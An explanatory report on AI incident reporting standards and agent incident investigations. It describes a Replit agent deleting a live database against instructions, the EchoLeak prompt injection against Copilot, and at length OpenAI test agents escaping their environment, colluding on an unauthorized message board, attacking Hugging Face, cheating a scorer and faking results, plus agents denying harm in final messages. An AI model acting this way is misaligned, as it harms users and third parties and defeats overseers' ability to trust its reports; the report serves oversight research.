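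Report forms will not capture every fact, so Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency, similar to the NTSB, to investigate significant incidents. Investigators could ask how far the nurses relied on the ratings, which safeguards had failed, and whether other patients had been harmed without anyone noticing. A developer reporting on its own product may not know these things or may not want to disclose them.

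### Flaws found before any harm

Suppose a researcher tests TriageAid before any hospital installs it. They shorten some made-up notes, leave the symptoms unchanged and see the urgency ratings fall. Most incident forms would be a poor fit for this finding because there is no date of occurrence, injured patient or response to describe.

The researcher could still use the OECD form, because it includes "hazard" in its severity scale and has an optional field for steps to reproduce the problem. CSET's list covers near misses but leaves out hazards. Dixon and Frase think voluntary reporting may suit hazards better, and they warn that too many reports of issues and risks could overwhelm a mandatory system.

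Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a separate flaw report for general-purpose AI systems, with a standard format that makes flaws easier to report, reproduce and prioritise. They also call for disclosure programmes that protect outside researchers from legal action, and for better ways to share reports with everyone a flaw may affect.

Incident reports and flaw reports need different evidence. An incident report has to show that an event happened and that the system played a part in it. A flaw report mainly has to let somebody else repeat the result, so the researcher should supply the exact version of the system, the test notes and the ratings. With these, TriageAid's developer could run the same test that afternoon and again after the repair. Few incident reports are as useful to an engineer. But the flaw report could not show how often nurses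 write short notes or whether they correct bad ratings, which only becomes clear when hospitals use the tool.

Ideally, the two reports would share an identifier. If a hospital later reported an incident with TriageAid, readers could then see whether the developer already knew about the flaw and how it had responded.

### From a framework to standards

The European Commission (2025) says in its draft guidance that it seeks to align its monitoring with the OECD framework "wherever possible", but the forms match only in part. An official converting an EU report to the OECD's seven required fields could copy the description and the submitter's details, and roughly translate the harm type and severity. The official would have to write a title, work out the link between system and incident from free text, and look elsewhere for supporting material. The Commission published a separate template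 for the most powerful general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

International standards could make the forms more alike. McGregor credits the OECD framework with prompting work at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).

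The ISO project began under the OECD's title, as BSI's *Common reporting framework for AI incidents* shows. The project, now called ISO/IEC 25870, was registered on 7 July 2025, according to *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* (2025), a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). In June 2026, ISO's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* still listed it as a new project for which a working group had prepared a draft. NIST slides describe the draft as specifying a "minimally sufficient" set of data elements for describing an incident.

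The planned ISO standard is narrower than the OECD framework because it covers only incidents "that have occurred", whereas the OECD form also accepts hazards, which the OECD defines to include near misses. If ISO keeps that scope and the OECD's definition of an incident, the standard will not cover a near miss in which an AI system misrated a patient but an alert nurse sent the patient to a doctor in time.

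ETSI has moved faster. It told the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) about its plans in August 2025, as ITU's *LS/i on new work item in ETSI TC SAI* (2025) records. In March 2026, ETSI published the first two parts, *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026) and *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026). The second presumably gives organisations a common format for exchanging reports.

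Both parts come from ETSI's committee on securing AI, which may influence who adopts them. McGregor argues that cybersecurity and general safety specialists have different priorities and methods, and that imposing one group's rules on the other slows adoption. TriageAid's error, for example, involved no attacker. McGregor still advises governments to start with AI security incidents, because institutions for collecting them already exist and companies put up less political resistance. This is probably easier, but it would leave cases like TriageAid until later.

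Agarwal and Nene, who had earlier compared the fields of public incident databases, proposed in 2025 that India add AI incidents to its telecommunications rules. They argue that existing laws focus on cyberattacks and data breaches, and so miss other failures, such as biased decisions or a gradual loss of performance. They propose requiring reports of high-risk AI failures and having an existing government body collect them. Under such rules, a phone company might have to report an AI system that kept giving one district worse service, even if nobody had hacked the network.

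## Recording incidents that involve AI agents

An AI agent carries out a whole task by taking actions itself, usually over many steps, whereas TriageAid, the invented hospital tool, gives a nurse one rating at a time. Most current agents combine a language model with software that lets the model use tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a computer's command line. If someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug, it may read files, change them and run tests before anyone looks at its work.

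### Why public accounts rarely show the cause

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer had declared a code freeze and told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

To prevent a repeat, an engineer needs to know why the agent ran those commands. It may have disregarded the freeze, or it may have had no sign that the database was the live one. Better training might help in the first case, while in the second it would be safer to keep the live database's password from the agent. Journalists seldom have any of the evidence needed to tell which explanation is right: the agent's prompts (the instructions it received), the reasoning it wrote before acting, its tool calls (the commands it sent and the replies it got) and its permissions.

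In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild agent incidents from public reports and found out how much information was missing. They used AI agents for most of the work and first compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available. They had to correct 76 records, usually a number, a date or a model name. Seven remained unconfirmed and two conflicted with their sources. One headline, for instance, blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

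The researchers then built 108 offline simulations of 96 incidents, nearly all with a control version that removed only the cause given in the incident report. In the Replit case, that cause was the use of one database for both the agent's development work and the live site. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The shared database is therefore a plausible cause, but the experiment can't show that it was the actual cause in 2025, because the researchers used other models and filled gaps in the public account with neutral guesses.

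Five current models failed to reproduce the harm in 51 of the 108 simulations, and 11 of those 51 needed a detail about the product that the reports had left out. After more attempts with changed simulations and older models, the harm had still not been reproduced in 12. For seven of these, the reports described the destructive command but little of the conversation and tool output before it.

An agent's own account of an incident is a poor substitute for a record of its actions. In the simulations, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. Replit's agent did write "I deleted the entire database without permission", but a model produces such a message after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

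### A framework from accident analysis

Investigators in aviation use a scheme that traces an accident back from a pilot's unsafe act to the conditions around it, the supervision, and the organisation's own processes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this idea of a chain of causes and divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools.
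- Contextual factors belong to a particular use. They include how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it came across.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may fail to notice something (observation), misjudge what it means (understanding), choose a bad course (decision-making) or carry out a good plan badly (action execution).

Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive" for flaws that an investigator can observe in an agent's output or behaviour. It doesn't imply that agents think like people. System and contextual factors lead to these errors, which are the step closest to the incident.

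Suppose a coding agent has to add payments to a website. Overlooking payment code that already exists would be an observation error. Not realising that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly would be an error of understanding. Building its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available would be a decision-making error, and leaving out error-handling code would be an execution error.

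System factors can be hard even for the developer to identify. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. Investigators could not have discovered this from the log of one flattering conversation, and would need a record of what changed between versions.

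The framework therefore calls for three kinds of information, and separates what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Information | Include in the report | Keep for investigators | Causes it helps identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of each model and component, including prompts, web pages, reasoning and actions, with times and version labels | System factors from scaffolding logs; contextual factors from user prompts and outside content; all three from reasoning and actions |
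| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training details, test results, change logs, and a secure way to examine and rerun the system | Mainly system factors; a rerun can help with all three |
| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, functions, instructions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, how it got access, errors, and the tool's state before and after | Contextual factors |

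For the Replit deletion, tool information would show which database the commands reached and whose credentials the agent used. But some facts might not be in any log. If an agent operates a browser, for example, saved screenshots may not show that the user accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users for such details, as many software companies do after a crash.

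The agent's written reasoning is appealing evidence because it can contain an explicit plan. In one test of an OpenAI agent, it included a strategy for cheating by skipping checks on its code. But Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Training that penalises a model for writing about cheating can also lead it to hide the cheating.

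The simulations by Wang, Alam and colleagues suggest how other logs can help. In 164 harmful sessions with two of the models, the agent never mentioned the hazard in its text before the harmful step. But in 64 of those sessions, a tool had already shown the agent evidence of the hazard. The agent seems to have missed or misunderstood that evidence, while in the other 100 sessions it may have lacked the information. An investigator with only the agent's written reasoning could not have told the two groups apart.

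### EchoLeak, from event to probable cause

In June 2025 researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. No source documented harm to a customer, so under the OECD's definitions it was a hazard.

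Ezell and colleagues use public information to trace the event to causes in each of their three groups. The contextual factor is that Copilot had access to an inbox containing an attacker's instructions. The system factor is that its scaffolding neither filtered out those instructions nor stopped the confidential output. The cognitive error could be either that Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or that it did distinguish them and complied anyway.

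The probable cause is therefore untrusted text in the inbox, inadequate filters and one of two errors by the model. Public advisories don't show which error it made. Microsoft might label outside text more clearly if the model couldn't tell the instructions apart, but clearer labels would do little good if it could.

To judge whether Microsoft removed the underlying weakness or only blocked one way of exploiting it, outside investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, and the model's reasoning and outputs. They would also need documentation of the defences before and after the repair.

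The framework is useful for generating questions, but the case study doesn't test whether it leads to correct answers. Ezell and colleagues also don't report whether two investigators working separately would choose the same factors. They admit that system and contextual factors can overlap, and recommend choosing whichever category best helps to find a remedy. That is sensible for a single investigation but would make counts across many investigations less reliable.

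### The Agent Incident Registry

Company logs are mostly unavailable, so Kumar and colleagues tried to learn as much as possible about agent failures from public sources. Their Agent Incident Registry had 487 records in September 2026, covering events disclosed since 2022.

The registry accepts an event if a generative AI system or an autonomous machine acted, became a target, produced output that a person acted on, or underwent a limited security test. The event must also involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. The curators exclude deepfakes, audits of biased output, and non-generative systems that rank people or decide who is eligible. These rules would presumably exclude the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Kumar and colleagues state that the registry can't support general claims about automated discrimination.

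Each record needs a source that the curators could open and a word-for-word quotation that supports the event. The curators began with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates. They keep another 52 leads without usable support in a separate list and exclude them from all statistics.

The registry's required fields cover the kind of system, how independently it acted, what triggered the failure, whether the agent itself took the harmful action, which safeguards existed and what followed. The autonomy label is based on how the agent acted in the incident, not on how the product is marketed. The Replit agent counts as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but was working on a task the user had set. The registry also separates real harm, as in the Replit case, from demonstrations such as EchoLeak.

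General databases cover a wider range of harms but require less information about how an agent failed:

| Collection | What one record covers | Main labels | How the agent failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An incident and its source reports | Harm, plus optional schemes | Optional labels for autonomy and causes |
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard, from grouped news articles | Harm, severity, people affected, place | No explicit requirement |
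| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Risk, harm, sector, system, governance | No explicit requirement |
| MIT tracker | An incident from the AI Incident Database | Cause, type of risk, severity | No explicit requirement |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign or vulnerability | Type of system, safeguards, role of the agent, outcome | Required, or marked as unknown |

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. It reports that neither database records the agent's autonomy, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. The claim about autonomy is slightly overstated, since one of CSET's optional schemes has a field for it, as Tay's record shows, but most records lack that scheme's labels.

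The missing fields matter because they help explain why nobody prevented the harm. Wang, Zhu and colleagues classified the agents' autonomy themselves and found 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it. In 54 of these, the agent was acting on its own between points of human involvement. One coding agent, for example, deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Requiring approval before deletion might have helped, but telling users to watch more closely would have made little difference.

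Even the Agent Incident Registry lacks much of this information. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources had no information on whether safeguards worked. The extent of the agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487. Information on whether an action was reversible was too sparse to analyse.

The registry at least makes these gaps visible by marking them "unknown". Unlike a blank on the OECD's report form, which can mean more than one thing, "unknown" means only that the source doesn't establish the fact. Readers therefore shouldn't conclude that there was no safeguard just because a record doesn't mention one.

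Kumar and colleagues found actual harm in 81 of the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, or 24%. This share is weak evidence of how risky agents are, because it depends on how events become public. Across the whole registry, only five of the 285 records from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations involved harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. When the researchers excluded the ten websites that supplied the most records, the 24% share rose to 40%.

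The same problem affects the apparent link between autonomy and harm. Harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants, but disclosures and demonstrations made up 26 of the 59 fully autonomous records and 76 of the 83 assistant records. Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to attribute the difference in harm to autonomy.

The registry proved more useful for checking what safety tests leave out. The researchers compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in information that an agent reads. The registry records 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would not test for failures like Replit's.

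Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could influence which incidents they collect and how they label them. But Wang, Alam and colleagues found the same pattern in their own collection, where 62 of the 72 incidents that did harm in ordinary use involved no attacker. The two collections draw on many of the same kinds of public sources, so this support is only partly independent.

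### Failures that monitors do not notice

Even complete logs are of little use if nobody knows that something went wrong. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers, customers and other people raised 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors raised the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people raised only 13.7%. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

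One monitor in the study raised an alert if more than 4% of requests failed within an hour. It would detect an outage but not nonsensical or offensive output, because those requests technically succeed. Such invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the severe incidents that the researchers studied in depth. Microsoft had also adapted many of its monitors from other kinds of services, and 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview.

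The 38.3% figure shouldn't be applied directly to agents, because it comes from one company and monitors may have improved since early 2024. Microsoft also used "incident" more broadly, to include slow responses and failed installations that may have harmed nobody. But the reason monitors missed invalid output probably applies to agents too, since a command that deletes the wrong database can finish without an error message.

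Sidhu and colleagues conclude that automated detection is necessary but not sufficient. Their results concern alerts, so they don't show that the logs lacked the evidence. In many cases, the logs may have contained evidence that nobody looked for until a customer complained. Companies therefore need a way for people to report problems and a way to match each complaint to the right log. OpenAI, for instance, has let users include a conversation's identifier with their feedback.

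Sidhu and colleagues found explicit reporting channels in the published safety frameworks of six of 11 AI developers, though the other five may have channels that their frameworks don't mention.

The logs also have to cover more than the model. Chen and colleagues found that one symptom could have several causes. Gibberish, for example, might come from a faulty processor, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse of the service. A record of prompts and answers alone would not show that the processor was faulty.

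### How much to keep, and who may see it

The strongest objection to full logging is privacy. An agent's log may contain a user's emails, purchases and account details, and messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it.

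These limits protect users but can destroy evidence. If a customer takes six weeks to notice that an agent deleted the wrong files, a log kept for 30 days will already be gone. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an incident needs investigation. They also propose keeping logs longer for riskier tasks, such as financial decisions, and restricting which customers can opt out of storage.

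That is a reasonable compromise, but risky tasks often involve the most sensitive data. Keeping a banking agent's data for longer would help investigators but make a leak more damaging. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting only what is necessary, replacing names with codes and limiting access. They acknowledge that others can sometimes re-identify people in anonymised data, and that removing details can make an incident harder to trace. For example, if an agent confuses two patients with similar names and sends a medical letter to the wrong one, an investigator who sees only codes may not be able to tell why.

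Trade secrets are easier to protect, because investigators can examine a system without publishing its design. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators on-site access or a restricted connection to the model, and redacting the logs in the ordinary report. The public would then have to trust an investigation it couldn't check, so they also call for partial releases of data or regular reports on trends. However, regulators may lack the expertise to use this access well.

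Investigators also need to be able to trust the company's logs. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that unauthorised changes can be detected, and recording who opens them. Falsified logs complicated the investigation of the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

Storage cost is the hardest objection to weigh because Ezell and colleagues give no figures for it. Companies could reduce the cost by keeping some information longer than the rest. Software versions, times, tool names and permissions take up little space and usually reveal less about users than their conversations do. A company could keep these records for years after deleting everything else, unless the law required it to preserve more. For the Replit deletion, these records would show which database the agent could reach and with whose credentials, though probably not why it ran the commands.

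## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as told in successive reports

Outsiders seldom get to read an AI company's logs, but three researchers did after an incident in July 2026. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

Over the next six weeks, both companies and the outside researchers published accounts of the event. Comparing these accounts is useful because each group had different evidence and different reasons to write.

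### The accounts in order

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anybody knew whose agents had broken in. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date.

Hugging Face published a much longer account on 27 July, with contributions from OpenAI. The account had named authors and gave times to the minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI added updates to its own notice on 28 and 29 July. In early August, it presented a timeline at Black Hat, a security conference. Willison (2026) summarized that timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

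On 26 August, OpenAI and the outside researchers each published a long report. OpenAI released its technical report with a summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The outside researchers' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), described a week of the agents' activity. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

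| Date in 2026 | Author | Evidence the author had | What the account added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Its own record of over 17,000 events | An autonomous agent system had reached some internal data and credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own systems, early in the investigation | The agents ran on OpenAI's models, in a test with some safeguards off |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | Agents' logs from a code sandbox, and help from OpenAI | About 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July |
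| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI | The same systems, with outside advisers | One model was a research prototype; agents had also used four accounts on other services |
| Early August | OpenAI, in a talk | Its continuing investigation | Agents had been exchanging messages without permission since May |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Its own logs, staff and training records | Missed warnings, likely causes and planned repairs |
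| 26 August | Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and interviews | The number of agents, their reasoning, and falsified records |

### How the story changed

Hugging Face's first notice worked well as an alert. The company admitted it didn't know which model had powered the attack and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and gave an address for questions.

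Hugging Face also reported in the notice that it had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers, and recommended that other companies have one ready before an incident.

Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks that this notice had the right level of certainty for a first report, and that the public account changed later because the evidence did. That seems fair to Hugging Face. OpenAI's account changed in a more awkward way. Its notice of 21 July stated that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true but left out most of the story. The technical report gives this sequence:

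- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and saw agents getting internet access they shouldn't have had.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a security test, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline, but the leaders of the response did not recognise the significance of the message board.
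- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its security tests.
- On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. The companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

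OpenAI may not have connected the earlier warnings by 21 July, so the notice wasn't necessarily misleading. But an engineer who read only the notice would conclude that better isolation was the main lesson. The August report suggests that somebody also has to pass early observations on to the people who can stop a test. A warning didn't get from one team to another within OpenAI, much as a warning didn't get from one airline to another before the crash of TWA Flight 514.

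OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. However, it leaves the question of how it handles such incidents to a separate review, which was still under way in August. Readers therefore know that staff let the test continue on 27 June, but not what the staff knew at the time or who had the authority to overrule them.

OpenAI's explanation of the agents' behavior also changed. In July, it wrote that the agents were trying to obtain the solutions to ExploitGym, the test of hacking skills they were taking. An agent passes an ExploitGym task by submitting a specific piece of data called a flag. By August, OpenAI had found that most of the agents already had the correct flag through cheating. They kept going because they expected the automated scorer to also check how they had obtained it.

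OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the agents gained nothing from the extra effort. Wijk and colleagues likewise conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

This difference affects the remedy. If the agents had only been looking for the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on hiding them better, but that would do little about agents that already have an answer and are trying to make it look legitimate. It would make more sense to remove tasks that no agent can solve honestly, or to let an agent report that it is stuck.

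OpenAI's figures support this. The test had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Wijk and colleagues cite a higher figure from ExploitGym's developers, who estimate that agents cannot exploit about 30% to 40% of the target programs in the intended way. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it.

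### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI's narrative of the intrusion describes what individual agents did but not how many there were. Hugging Face, which could see only its own side of the intrusion, wrote in July of "an autonomous AI agent" in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, according to an excerpt posted by skybrian. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

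The involvement of 700 agents suggests a common cause rather than a fluke. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few per cent took part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. This gives engineers who want to prevent a repeat good reason to stop agents from finding each other. The comparison is imperfect, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for the message board and may also have been more willing to attack.

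The transcripts also helped show whether agents had misunderstood their situation or knowingly gone ahead, a question that stayed open in the EchoLeak case. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, most commonly to help the group's research into the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

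In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this was an error of decision-making, not of understanding. Telling the agents more clearly what was off limits would probably not have been enough. The agents' actions were also consistent with their written reasoning.

Agents deliberately faked results in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, which is the most troubling finding for anyone who relies on activity logs. Neither OpenAI's July notice nor the technical report's narrative of the intrusion mentions the faked results. The known cases were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the recorded output was the word "SPOOFTEST". It seems the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and only rarely people.

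Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they cannot rule it out, since a good forgery would be hard to detect. They also cannot be sure that the message board was unaltered, because OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to make editing or deleting messages feasible. They think it unlikely that agents changed much, partly because the agents had little reason to.

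Companies can keep logs where the agents cannot reach them. In October, METR recommended treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the outside report astonishing and OpenAI's disappointing, with little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. The contrast is fair, but it understates the value of OpenAI's report, which covers the missed alerts, the damage to OpenAI's own systems and the repairs. The outside investigators did not examine these.

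### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation was small. OpenAI first offered the three investigators two days on its premises, from 29 to 31 July. After they raised questions about gaps in the data, it invited them back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August.

Those return visits made a large difference to the evidence. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. Staff had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so agents that used the message board without attacking anyone could easily have been missing. For the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any run in the relevant week that had touched the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

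The investigators then tested whether the set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they had captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

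Other investigators could copy this check, because it compares a company's selection of logs with a second record of the same events. OpenAI supplied both in this case, and the check would be even stronger if the second record came from a source other than the company.

Wijk and colleagues also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents and how OpenAI had put the datasets together. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

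Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators could not read everything. They had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

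The reading agents mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers caught no outright lies but are not confident that they would have caught one.

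The figure of about 1,200 agents is probably the most dependable finding, since a plain text search turned up almost exactly that many transcripts. Claims about what most agents wanted are less firm because they depend much more on AI summaries. A second model from a different company might have caught some of the errors, though it could have made its own.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

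1. Which models took part, and how was OpenAI using them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards from May and the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement ruled out judging OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.

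OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the final text. It allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. It also cut some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators negotiated wording to show where OpenAI had removed information, and the front page carries a statement that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. After further comments from OpenAI, the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

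Critics say an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation chooses the dates, limits the questions, can delete passages from the report and decides whether to invite the same investigators back. Some want a neutral body to have the kind of access the NTSB has after a plane crash, guaranteed by law if necessary.

Wijk and colleagues accept part of this. They write that they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. But they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, and they credit OpenAI with sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and expanding the data it shared when they asked. They think the exercise sets an excellent precedent.

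The criticism applies more to the scope than to the findings. A company trying to flatter itself would be unlikely to publish that 700 of its agents joined an attack and that some had falsified their records. But the excluded questions are mostly about OpenAI's own conduct. For example, the alert of 27 June fell within the agreed period, but the investigators could not examine why staff had let the test continue. The redaction statement doesn't address this, because it covers only what OpenAI removed from the answers, not the questions that were excluded.

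In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which two outsiders, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tried to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. The results are useful evidence about OpenAI's monitoring, but they don't explain why people failed to act on the alerts they received in June and July.

### What METR would have asked

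METR had published its own plan for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

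Such an investigation would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. It would also examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for root causes, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones to give the public basic facts sooner.

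| What METR proposes | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, some with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
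| Experiments that remove parts of the training data, for the most thorough investigations | Outside the scope |
| A judgement on the planned repairs | Outside the scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The missing model is probably the biggest gap. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and says it also barred its own researchers from using it. That is understandable for a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant nobody could rerun the test with one thing changed, as Wang, Alam and colleagues did in their simulations of other incidents. For example, an investigator might have given the same model only solvable tasks to see whether it still looked for ways to cheat.

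Without such experiments, the public explanation of how training contributed comes from OpenAI alone. The company reviewed its training records and found that elaborate cheating and severe forms of unauthorized communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI believes the communication began because agents trained to work together on other tasks carried the habit over. The explanation is plausible, and the rising rates are relevant evidence, but the outside investigators had no mandate to check either.

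METR can at least show that the problem extends beyond one company. Its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

### Other disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began publishing such cases more regularly in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes six reports as the first under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the cases came from training or evaluation and included attempts to hide mistakes and fabricate data. The framework covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems.

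*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also introduced a process for employees to report safety issues internally. A process like this might have helped the team that noticed the message board in May.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the four newest as "critical", but it had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. A long delay does little harm if a report is meant for studying causes and somebody has kept the logs, but it does much more harm if the report is meant as an alert.

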